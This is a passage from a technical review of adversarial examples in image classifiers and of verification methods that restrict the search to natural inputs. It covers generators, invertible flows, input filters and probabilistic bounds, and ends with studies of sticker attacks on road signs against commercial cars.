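Here $g\tau^2$ is roughly the squared length of a cluster's shift off the subspace. The assumptions keep it bounded, so as the gap increases, the bound on attack length levels off above zero. The bound on the change per coordinate falls to zero, because the same length is spread over more coordinates. For attacks inside the subspace, the bound on length is comparable or slightly lower. The theory therefore shows that an attack leaving the subspace can become arbitrarily faint in each pixel, but not that the shortest attack leaves the subspace.

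Simulations with $k=100$ followed the predicted pattern. Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the number of pixels without adding information. Shorter attacks succeeded against networks trained on the larger images, and the attack length levelled off as the border grew. But these were convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across the whole image, including the border. Neither Haldar and colleagues' theorem nor Melamed's covers networks with shared weights.

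In a third test, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, from about 21 to 23 by the maximum-likelihood formula, while vulnerability rose with resolution. Part of this rise occurred because they let the attack change each pixel value by the same amount at every resolution, and going from 64 to 320 pixels per side multiplies the total length of such a change by five.

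### Does the weakness survive training to convergence?

Haldar and colleagues argue that Melamed's adversarial examples result from large starting weights and training that stops early, and would disappear at convergence. In the linear example, the untrained weights keep their total length of 5.54, but $w_1$ continues to grow because a larger score always lowers the loss a little. So the boundary slowly turns until it is perpendicular to the line.

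But the turn is extremely slow. With a learning rate of 0.01, the score of a training point after $t$ steps is about $\log(t/4)$. After a million steps the score is 12.4, and an attack off the line needs a distance of $12.4/5.54\approx 2.2$. It takes about four trillion steps before an attack off the line needs to go as far as one that crosses to the other class along it. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter in practice because training is finite, but they deny that these weights are the main cause of the weakness.

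Their own simulations support this, since smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights made the networks only slightly more robust. But these simulations and Melamed's experiment each confirm a theory on data built to match it. The simulated data included the cluster shifts, so the networks had something to learn off the subspace, whereas Melamed's data lay exactly in a subspace and gave the networks nothing to learn off it.

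For photographs, Haldar's account seems more accurate. Camera noise makes photographs vary slightly in every direction, so no weight is completely untrained, and a common penalty would shrink whatever remains of the initial random weights. Adversarial perturbations also often work on networks other than the one they were made for. Leftover random weights can't explain this, because they differ from one network to the next, but networks that learn the same faint patterns from similar data would share weak directions. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer the main open problem for their own model. The transfer suggests that training data shape much of the weakness, though not that cluster shifts are the right description of it.

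Convergence may even create new weaknesses. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identify settings in which training provably ends at a network that small perturbations can fool, even though a robust network that fits the training data exists. The cause is the tendency toward wide margins, which also turns the boundary the right way in the linear example. Melamed and colleagues point out that the result requires training images that are nearly at right angles to each other and covers only attacks on those images.

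### Fragile features

Another explanation comes from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which Shamir and colleagues describe in a two-class version. One network is trained on pictures of cats and guacamole, then used to turn every training picture into an adversarial example of the other class. A second network is trained from scratch on the altered pictures, each labelled as the other class. None of the pictures labelled "cat" look like cats, yet the second network classifies a significant share of ordinary cat pictures correctly.

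Ilyas and colleagues conclude that images contain features that predict the class but are so fragile that a tiny perturbation reverses them. People don't notice these features, but networks use them because they help predict the class. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The altered cat pictures lie just below the first network's boundary and the altered guacamole pictures just above it. To fit the wrong labels, the second network's boundary has to lie between these shifted pictures and the original sheet, which is roughly where the first network's boundary was. Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary and associate the off-manifold directions with the fragile features.

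Haldar's shifts connect the two accounts. A small shift that differs between classes is a predictive feature, but a fragile one, because a short step off the subspace can cancel it. On this view, networks are weak off the manifold partly because the training data contain some faint, useful information about those directions, which qualifies the idea that they contain none.

### High-dimensional geometry and image size

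A third group of theories blames the geometry of high-dimensional space itself, as Gilmer's theorem does for data on spheres. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, review these theories and test them on photographs. One theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, applies to any classifier that gives a class less than half of the box. An image from that class is either misclassified already or lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

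$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the class's highest density, on a scale where uniform static has density 1. For static, the theorem already gives a probability above 99% at a distance of $\varepsilon = 1$. But by the cautious estimate for CIFAR-10, nine in ten photographs fit into $10^{-2589}$ of the box's volume, so $U$ is at least about $10^{2589}$ for at least one class. For that class, the theorem's bound is vacuous until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 44, nearly twice the distance between two images of static.

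Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reached the same conclusion by enclosing the images of each class in a box aligned with their main directions of variation. The volume of these boxes shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, which makes the theorem's bound meaningless for attacks of realistic size. A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are concentrated in this way and are also far enough apart.

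They then attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, each with one of three defences or none, on three tasks and at four resolutions. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per side, this figure fell for the most robust networks by a factor of about 6 on food photographs, 15 on vegetable seeds and over 20 on identifying which AI generator made an image.

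For the most robust networks, however, the total length of the attack rose from about 2.9 to 4.6 on seeds and from 2.0 to 5.2 on food when images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, which gave them 39 times as many values. Enlarging the images also moved them farther apart, by a factor of 6.25, so the attacks became shorter relative to the distances between images. On seeds, this relative length fell to about a quarter of what it had been. Larger images are more vulnerable in that sense, but not because the same distance in pixel space is enough for an attack at every size.

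The study can't separate the theories, because raising the resolution of a photograph increases the codimension but also adds fine detail from which a network can learn fragile features. The effect was largest when networks had to identify the generator, a task that presumably depends on faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks. Comparing genuine high-resolution images with low-resolution images enlarged by copying pixels could separate the effect of codimension from that of detail.

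### What the theories predict for a violation fraction

All of these theories concern the distance from natural images to the nearest error. Melamed's and Haldar's also predict that the same direction leads to errors from many inputs. But uniform noise almost never moves far in any given direction. In the linear example, an error lies only 0.18 away, yet the flat-boundary formula gives a violation fraction of about $10^{-23}$ for a small box with $\varepsilon=8/255$.

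The violation fraction over the whole box can be somewhat informative. Suppose the linear classifier is required to answer according to which half of the line is closer to the input. After early training, the untrained weights still dominate, and the classifier violates this property on about 49% of the box. By the time changing its answer takes as large a move off the line as along it, the fraction has fallen to about 25%. Robustness near the data and the violation fraction improve together because the classifier has a single flat boundary through the whole box, so turning it near the data also turns it far away.

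Dimples in the decision boundary remove the link between the violation fraction and how hard a network is to attack. If adversarial training deepens them from 0.1 to 1, attacks off the manifold have to go ten times as far. But if the boundary moves only within a distance of 1 of the data, the violation fraction over the whole box changes by at most the share of the box that lies within that distance, which is negligible.

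## Can verification be confined to natural inputs?

A violation fraction over the whole box mostly measures the network's behavior on static, and one over a small box mostly measures its behavior on fine noise. Several groups have therefore changed the region that the verifier searches, using a second network trained on natural images to define which inputs count. This learned region is only as accurate as the second network, whereas a box can be specified exactly.

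### A generator in front of the classifier

The usual construction joins two networks. A generator $G$ turns a short latent vector $z$ into an image, and the classifier $N$ labels that image. Together they form one network with the latent vector as its input. For a region $Z$ of latent space, the verifier has to decide whether

$$N(G(z))\ \text{satisfies the property for every } z\in Z .$$

Existing verifiers can attempt this because the joined network is just a deeper network with fewer inputs. If the property fails at some $z$, the image $G(z)$ is a counterexample.

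For the two-pixel camera, the generator is known exactly. It turns the lamp's angle into a picture, and $Z$ is the range of angles from 0 to 90 degrees. With the search confined to the arc, the classifier with a violation fraction of 40% passes and the one with a fraction of 0.8% fails at every angle, which puts the two in the right order.

For photographs, the generator has to be learned. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) call their version of this method DFV. They mostly used the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that its latent numbers roughly follow a standard Gaussian. Their main test used Fashion-MNIST and 20 properties that need no true label. One required the network to rate "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it classifies an image as a sneaker. They ran four attacks and three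 verifiers five times on each property.

The attacks' counterexamples looked like random noise without the generator, but most looked at least a little like boots, trousers or sandals once it was added. Toledo and colleagues also scored each counterexample by how closely a larger VAE could reproduce it, and the median score rose from under 0.1 to over 0.6. The PGD attack found counterexamples in 71 of 100 runs with the generator, down from 85. One verifier, nnenum, proved the property in 25 runs, whereas no verifier had proved anything without the generator.

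Counterexamples from DFV tended to have higher similarity scores than the median real test image. The score therefore partly measures how easily a VAE can reproduce an image, which favors images generated by another VAE trained on the same data. The improvement is still visible in the pictures, but a similarity score over 0.6 doesn't mean that the counterexamples are more natural than photographs. The 25 proofs are also narrow. To suit all the verifiers, this generator had only two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons, so each proof covers only a two-dimensional surface of blurry clothing images in a 784-dimensional space.

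The choice of generator also affects how many violations PGD finds. Toledo and colleagues tested DroNet, a network that steers a drone from 200 by 200 pixel images, on properties such as not turning sharply when a collision is unlikely. PGD found violations in all 50 runs without a generator, in 28 with a VAE, and in 9 with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. The GAN's images were sharper than the VAE's but had fewer recognisable road features. PGD may have found fewer violations with the GAN because the GAN excluded more unnatural images, or because its images were less varied.

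### How much probability does the latent region hold?

Verifiers need a bounded region and a Gaussian is unbounded, so Toledo and colleagues limit each latent number to the interval from $-c$ to $c$. They describe the resulting cube as an outer approximation of the ball of radius $c$, and state that $c=5$ corresponds to verifying 99.99994% of the distribution.

That figure is correct for a single latent number. With $d$ latent numbers, the squared distance from the centre follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and its average is $d$. As $d$ grows, typical latent vectors move out of the ball. The cube does much better, because each number only has to stay within its own interval. These are the shares of a standard Gaussian that each region holds:

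| Latent numbers | Ball, radius 5 | Cube, $c=5$ | Cube, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% | 99.99994% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.84% | 99.9995% | 97.9% |
| 100 | about $10^{-13}$% | 99.994% | 76% |
| 512 | practically 0% | 99.97% | 25% |

The claim is nearly right for the cube, which DFV verifies, though it is badly wrong for the ball. The Fashion-MNIST comparison used $c=3$ with two latent variables, and that cube contains 99.5% of the Gaussian's probability. For a generator with 512 latent variables, as in the drone experiment, a cube with $c=3$ would contain only a quarter of it.

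The cube has a different problem, which is that nearly all of its volume consists of latent vectors that the decoder almost never received in training. With 100 latent numbers, a typical Gaussian vector is about 10 from the centre, but a typical point of the cube with $c=5$ is about 29 from it. A proof over the cube is valid for all of these vectors, but a counterexample may come from a corner where the decoder produces nonsense. Sampling the cube uniformly would also raise the original manifold objection, because nearly all the samples would be unlike the latent vectors used in training, just as nearly all uniformly sampled images are static.

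Finding a counterexample also doesn't show how probable it is. In another experiment with eight latent numbers, Toledo and colleagues varied $c$. At $c=0.25$, the cube holds only about two millionths of the Gaussian's probability, yet PGD found counterexamples in 25 of 100 runs. At $c=1.25$, the cube holds about 15%, and PGD found them in 95 runs.

All of these percentages are shares of probability under the Gaussian, not shares of natural images. If the decoder cannot generate a certain kind of shoe, even a region with 99.994% of the latent probability contains no shoes of that kind.

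### An invertible generator

A VAE doesn't guarantee that its most probable latent vectors produce the most probable images. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, in *VeriFlow* (2026), address this with a flow, which is an invertible generative model $F$. It has as many latent numbers as pixel values, and every image has exactly one latent vector. If $p_B$ is the density of the latent vectors, the density of an image $x$ is

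$$p(x)=p_B\big(F^{-1}(x)\big)\cdot\left|\det\frac{\partial F^{-1}}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant measures how much the inverse map stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. In many flows it varies from place to place, so a dense latent region can end up as a sparse region of images. Abu Zaid and colleagues build their flow from steps that keep it constant. A two-dimensional example of such a step is

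$$x_1=z_1,\qquad x_2=z_2+\max(0,z_1).$$

This moves each point up by an amount that depends on its horizontal position, which changes shapes but not areas. Subtracting the same amount reverses the move. When the determinant is constant, $p(x)$ is proportional to $p_B(z)$, so the densest images come from the densest latent vectors.

They can then choose a latent density that falls as $|z_1|+\dots+|z_n|$ grows. The set of densest images with total probability $q$ is exactly what the flow produces from

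$$\{z:\ |z_1|+\dots+|z_n|\le r(q)\},$$

where $r(q)$ is the value that this sum stays below with probability $q$. In two dimensions the region is a diamond, and in higher dimensions it is still called a ball, for this way of measuring distance. It has flat sides, and the flow is linear on pieces, so verifiers for ReLU networks can handle both.

Abu Zaid and colleagues (2024) showed the benefit with an example in an earlier version of the paper. The property required a classifier to be confident whenever it labeled an image 0 or 9. An ordinary verifier returned noise as counterexamples, while one confined to the flow's dense set returned images that looked like typical digits.

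The 2026 version also tests whether the flow matches real data. For images of the digit 0, the latent vectors' distances from the centre closely followed the intended distribution; the largest gap between the two cumulative curves was 0.0375 ($p=0.152$). If the mismatch is moderate, the user can adjust the radius until the set contains the desired share of held-out images.

But the directions of the latent vectors didn't match those of an ideal flow, in which each latent number is positive as often as it is negative. Only about half of the 784 numbers passed a check for this, and a test of whether the directions are spread evenly failed with a $p$-value of practically zero. Real digits therefore occupy only some directions within the ball. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that their dense sets contain real images very well but probably include unnatural ones too. This doesn't weaken a successful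 proof, which covers more inputs than it needs to, but some counterexamples may still be unnatural.

Even with a perfect flow, high-density inputs would not necessarily be natural. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Nobody would ever see that sequence, but any set of the most probable sequences has to include it. Images behave similarly, which is why Glow, another flow, assigned higher density to flat colours than to photographs.

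VeriFlow can also include a margin around the dense set. Abu Zaid and colleagues define a global version of robustness, in which the classifier must give every image in the set the same label as all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. This covers small off-manifold changes, which a plain generator excludes. However, the property can hold only if the classifier gives the whole set one label. The latent ball is connected and the flow is continuous, so the dense set is also connected. If it contained images labelled 3 and images labelled 8, it would also contain points on the border between labels, where robustness fails however small $\varepsilon$ is. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained the flow for this experiment only on the digit 0, which avoids the problem if the classifier labels the whole set 0.

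The runtime results don't yet show that the method works at the intended scale. Verifying the global property took 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 160 to 170 images separately. But the verifier behaved erratically with several joined networks, so the experiment replaced the dense set with a small box that held less than 1% of it. The classifier had two layers and 91% accuracy.

### Filtering inputs instead of generating them

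A learned model can also select the inputs to which a property applies. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) allows neural networks in the logical formula that states the property. For example, a property for a self-driving car could require the driving network to brake whenever a separate network detects a stop sign. This avoids having to define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

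To confine verification to natural inputs, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder $g$. The property then has to hold only for images that $g$ reproduces well:

$$\text{if } d\big(x,g(x)\big)\le\varepsilon,\ \text{then the classifier satisfies the property at } x .$$

This condition also admits images slightly off the learned surface, whereas the images from a generator with few latent numbers form a set of zero volume. The verifier still has to search the pixel space, though. For this test, Xie and colleagues shrank the images to 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels and used networks with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The property required the classifier to be confident about every image that passes the filter, and the verifier found counterexamples for every network.

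Filtering has a severe base-rate problem: natural images occupy so little of pixel space that even a filter that rarely errs can accept far more unnatural images than natural ones. Nine in ten CIFAR-10 photographs fit into a set that makes up $10^{-2589}$ of the possible images. Suppose a filter accepts that set and wrongly accepts just one in $10^{100}$ of the other images. It would then accept more than $10^{2488}$ unnatural images for every natural one. A verifier searches the whole accepted set for a failure, so it may return an unnatural image that the filter wrongly accepted.

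Filtering works much better when valid inputs are common. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) studies networks with a memory, which steer an agent through a grid with obstacles. The memory is a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises what the agent has seen and done. Most combinations of these numbers can't arise from any real history. The paper's tool, RNN-ProVe, records the hidden states that occur in training and trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then samples hidden states uniformly, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how often the agent takes an action that leads to a collision.

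On a 4 by 4 grid, an exact method restricted to feasible states gave a violation rate of 1.44%. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42%, while uniform sampling without the filter gave 23.87%. The differences were also large on bigger grids:

| Grid | All hidden states, uniformly | States that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 by 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 by 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

This is direct evidence for the manifold objection outside image classification. The unfiltered figures are too high, and they make the 4 by 4 grid look slightly worse than the 8 by 8 grid, although the 4 by 4 grid's rate over feasible states is about nine times lower.

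On the 4 by 4 grid, about 13% of a million samples passed the filter, which left about 130,000 to count. The method can't be used for photographs, because uniform sampling would practically never produce one. RNN-ProVe gives every feasible state the same weight, however often the agent reaches it, so 1.42% is not the rate at which the agent would fail in use.

### From volume to probability

A failure rate in use requires weights as well as a region. With a generator, the natural replacement for the violation fraction is

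$$p_G=\Pr_{z\sim P_Z}\big[\,N\text{ breaks the property at }G(z)\,\big],$$

where $P_Z$ is the distribution from which the generator normally draws its latent vectors. This is the quantity $p_D$ that PROVERO estimates, with $D$ equal to the distribution of generated images.

The two-pixel camera shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a new classifier outputs "first" up to a lamp angle of 54 degrees instead of 45. The tangent of 54 degrees is 1.376, so on the whole square the classifier outputs "first" when $x_2\le 1.376\,x_1$. It is wrong in the wedge between that line and the diagonal.

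- By uniform area, the violation fraction is $0.5-\frac{1}{2\cdot1.376}\approx 13.7\%$.
- If all lamp angles are equally likely, the failure rate is $9/90=10\%$.
- At a site where the lamp spends 1% of its time between 45 and 54 degrees, the failure rate is 1%.
- At a site where the lamp rests at 50 degrees for 60% of the day and otherwise stays outside that range, it is 60%.

Weighting the latent space uniformly is no safer than weighting the pixels uniformly. If a generator sets the angle to $\theta=90z^2$, with $z$ between 0 and 1, the errors lie between $z=0.707$ and $z=0.775$ and take up 6.7% of latent space, even though the pictures and the classifier haven't changed. If all angles are equally likely, $z$ has density $2z$, and the failure rate is again 10%. A latent failure rate is meaningful only under a latent distribution that makes the generator produce images at realistic frequencies.

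The last two figures in the list come from what software engineers call an operational profile, a description of how often a system receives each kind of input in use. If condition $j$ occurs with frequency $q_j$ and the failure rate under it is $v_j$, the overall failure rate is $\sum_j q_jv_j$. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1% of clear photographs and 8% of foggy ones. If 1% of the training photographs are foggy, a generator that copies this frequency gives a failure rate of about 0.18%. In a coastal town where 20% of photographs are foggy, the rate would be 1.68%. An engineer can correct for the frequency of fog in this way only if the generator can produce foggy images separately from clear ones.

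Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, measured such latent probabilities for handwritten digits. They trained one GAN per digit and called a classifier's accuracy on the generated images its global correctness. One small classifier scored 99.79% on the test set and 98.89% on images from the GANs. It scored 92.82% when the GANs were trained on digits that had been rotated, sheared and shifted. They also trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger dataset and got similar scores from both, so the drop to 92.82% probably comes from the added variation rather than from chance differences between GANs.

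These scores are close to the generator's limits. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four of the images were "rubbish" or were not identified correctly. A classifier error rate of 1.1% is below that 4%, so many of the classifier's "errors" could be images with no clear digit.

Fijalkow and Gupta also defined a stricter measure, global robustness. It requires that, for at least a given share of latent vectors, every latent vector within a distance $\varepsilon$ produces a correctly classified image. Estimating it by sampling would require a separate verification for each of tens of thousands of vectors. Each verification would take tens of seconds to minutes, so they considered it infeasible to compare many classifiers this way.

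Newer verifiers can give guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation under a chosen input distribution. Li and colleagues split the input space into boxes and prove some entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. For independent Gaussian inputs, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. Adding the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. For one ACAS Xu network, the probability of a violation was between 0.8% and 7.6%.

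This method accepts only Gaussian inputs, which rarely match an operational profile. A generator could help, because it turns Gaussian latent numbers into images with a much more complicated distribution, but it would have to use few latent numbers. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the two bounds already differed by 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the network and property.

### What the generator leaves out

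Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier makes no errors on a set of images, and that this set contains a fraction $q$ of the images the classifier will receive. The classifier's failure rate is then at most $1-q$. This guarantee is useful, but only as strong as the evidence for $q$. If 1,000 held-out images all lie in the set, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of images from the same source lie outside it. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million lie outside would take about three million images, all of them in the set.

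The missing images are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a set of the images with the highest probability density leaves out the rarest ones. The classifier may fail most often in rare conditions such as fog.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, developed a test for such omissions. They studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible. For each of 10,000 training images $x_i$, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator can produce:

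$$r_i=\min_{z}\ \|x_i-G(z,s_i)\| ,$$

where $s_i$ is the position and heading in the training image. The share of training images with $r_i$ below a chosen limit measures how much of the data the generator covers. Since a verifier does the search, it finds the minimum to within a set tolerance, whereas a gradient search could miss a closer image.

The test exposed a fault in one generator, which was trained as a GAN and mostly produced views of the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. This failure is called mode collapse. The distances for this generator were clearly larger than for a second one, which was trained to copy a better generator. Using the second generator, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from a wide range of starting positions and, if its initial heading was within 10 degrees, settle near the centre within 16 seconds. A proof using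 the collapsed generator would have been little evidence of how the aircraft behaves when a dash is in view.

Even when these distances are small, the proof does not cover the training images, because the network could respond correctly to the closest generated image and wrongly to $x_i$. To cover $x_i$, the verifier would also have to check a margin around each generated image that is at least as wide as $r_i$. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with noise to future work. The training images also came from a simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so we can't tell from the test whether the generator misses other weather or times of day.

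There is a trade-off between excluding bad images and keeping rare ones. Katz and colleagues noticed that their generator often produced artefacts near the edges of its latent space, so they limited both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, which removed 36% of the latent square. This hardly reduced coverage by their measure, but without such a test nobody would know what the cut had removed.

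Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out that if a decoder cannot generate a certain change, the verifier may wrongly certify the classifier as robust to it. For example, a decoder that never generates glasses would make any face classifier look robust to glasses.

### The cost of a better generator

A more realistic generator is usually a larger network, and the verifier has to analyse it together with the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the cost on a small network that classifies 64 by 64 pixel faces as male or female. Each of 100 queries asked whether the answer stays the same along a straight line in latent space between two versions of a face. They tried three decoders, and also a method of their own that leaves the decoder out of the proof. Lower FID scores are better:

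| Set-up | Activations to analyse | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 219 |
| Deep decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 107 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 90 |
| Without the decoder, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 102 |

The most realistic decoder produced no proofs at all, although the time limit was about 13 minutes per query.

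Their own method uses the classifier's early layers to turn an image into a list of features, and an added invertible layer to turn these features into latent numbers. The verifier takes a region of latent space, runs the added layer backwards to get the corresponding features, and checks only the remaining layers of the classifier. The method still needs a decoder for training and for displaying counterexamples, but the decoder can be large because the verifier never analyses it.

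The proof covers every image whose features fall in the chosen region, so it no longer depends on the decoder's image quality. But the classifier's own early layers now help determine which images belong there. If those layers distort a particular photograph, its features may fall outside the region and the proof won't cover it. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the network partly defines its own specification, and argue that a separate encoder would raise the same kind of problem. Counterexamples found in the latent space also don't always carry over to images. On faces, only 34% of them were still misclassified after decoding, although a short local search from each one then found a valid counterexample every time.

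The type of generator matters as well as its size. Many image generators end with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, while most verifiers are designed for functions made of straight pieces. Toledo and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a rough approximation made of straight pieces. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead enclosed the curve between straight lines and tightened them only where a false counterexample appeared. This let them verify small networks against learned changes to one image at a time, such as fog, blur and brightness. When verification fails, they suggest inspecting the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

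None of these studies put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Each denoising step runs a large network, and a verifier would have to analyse all of the steps in sequence.

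## Do failures on unnatural inputs matter for safety?

The fourth premise of the manifold objection is that inputs from the rest of the box do not reach the deployed network, so failures on them do no harm. A verifier that searches only a generator's images relies on this premise. Whether the premise holds depends on who or what supplies the inputs, and researchers who test software tend to view it differently from those who study attacks.

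### Behaviour without a right answer

Toledo and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that training approximates a partial function, which has values only for some inputs. For example, the function that maps pictures of clothes to types of clothes has no value for static. No answer for static is right or wrong, so they treat a network's behaviour off the data distribution as undefined. In their view, any violation a verifier reports there is false, and engineers waste time assessing, diagnosing and fixing it.

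They cite testing research as evidence that this happens. Existing test-generation tools produced mostly off-distribution inputs. Some of these tools try to exercise as much of the network's internal behaviour as possible, which can push the inputs further from the data. Dola and colleagues found that ignoring the distribution can also bias comparisons between testing methods.

Ordinary software verification has long used a similar restriction. Engineers verify a program together with an environment model, which describes the inputs the program can receive, and ignore failures that would need any other input. But they usually derive this model from the system's requirements, so somebody is responsible for making it true. For example, if a sensor is required to report temperatures between −40 and 85 degrees, its maker has to ensure that it does. A generator trained on photographs describes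 only what cameras recorded in the past, and nobody has guaranteed that future images will fit that description.

Undefined behaviour can also be dangerous. In C, the result of writing past the end of an array is undefined, and attackers have used such errors for decades to take over computers. The argument from partial functions is strongest for properties that depend on the input's true class. A property that forbids sharp turns by a drone near people doesn't depend on it, because the turn is just as dangerous if the camera sent static.

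### Counterexamples that an expert would reject

Verifiers can also report false violations on inputs close to an original image. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten 0 that a verifier changes slightly until the network reads it as a 6. If the new image does look like a 6, an expert would not call the network's answer a mistake.

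To find out how common this is, they ran a leading verifier on small boxes around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They used a group of other classifiers in place of the expert and accepted any label on which about 30% of them agreed. They then checked the results by hand for one network per dataset. For the MNIST network, the verifier had found counterexamples for 695 images, and they rejected 79 of them, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts.) For the CIFAR-10 network, they rejected 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

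About nine in ten counterexamples were therefore real errors by human judgment, although most of them probably lie off the manifold, as regular adversarial examples usually do. The others were false reports because their labels were ambiguous.

Afzal and colleagues then restricted the verifier to counterexamples that the network classified outside the acceptable labels. It still found one for 682 images in the MNIST test, and 660 of these passed the manual check. So for most images with an ambiguous counterexample, the network also made a clear mistake nearby, and the verifier had happened to return the ambiguous counterexample first.

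These results apply only to small boxes. The definition assumes that the expert can give every image at least one label, so it can't determine whether a network's output on an image of static is a violation.

### What attackers are free to submit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, take the opposite side. They sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit, and look for a real system that fits each case:

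| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Only a change that nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Any input with a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

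Most research on small perturbations assumes the situation in the first row. In the other rows, the attacker has no reason to stay close to a natural image. For example, someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of it, including a meaningless pattern.

They also tested the MNIST network that best resisted small perturbations at the time. Changing only unimportant background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit in a random direction fooled it after a median of six tries, so roughly one random line in nine worked for a typical digit. People can still read the altered digits. A verifier can't cover the background changes by using a wider box, because a box that wide would also contain images of other digits.

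However, some of their arguments suggest that failures on unnatural inputs matter less for safety. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Attackers can also submit ordinary photographs until the network gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers accuracy on photographs makes such errors easier to find.

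How much accuracy to give up depends on how often attackers are present. In the PRBench comparison, training with adversarial examples lowered a network's accuracy on clean images from 94.85% to 83.83% and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 46.34%. If a share $a$ of inputs comes from attackers, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when

$$46.34\,a>(94.85-83.83)(1-a),$$

which requires $a$ to be above 19%. For another pair of networks, Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a break-even point of 7.1%. These figures treat all errors as equally costly. If an attacker's success costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the 19% falls to about 0.2%.

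### Stickers on road signs

Road signs are the best-known physical test. Eykholt and colleagues misled a classifier by putting black-and-white stickers on real signs, in what *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits as the first study of how robust sign classifiers are. The paper explains that physical attacks need larger changes than digital ones because the pattern has to survive changes in light and viewing angle.

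An attacker who puts an adversarial sticker on a road sign changes the images that cameras collect there. The new images may resemble nothing in the training data. A manifold learned from earlier photographs would leave them out, so a proof confined to that manifold would not cover them.

Commercial cars have resisted most of these attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used three published attacks that try to hide a sign from the car. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack with two publicly available detectors. With stop signs and speed limit signs, this gave 30 combinations, which they tried three times each. The attack always failed in 28 combinations and always worked in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%.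 The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks that the attacks were not designed for.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is one reason. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even if the sign was visible for only a second and then disappeared for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If it succeeds with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$. The same memory helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. If the car detects it as real with probability 0.1 at each of the ten moments, the attack succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$.

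But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory.

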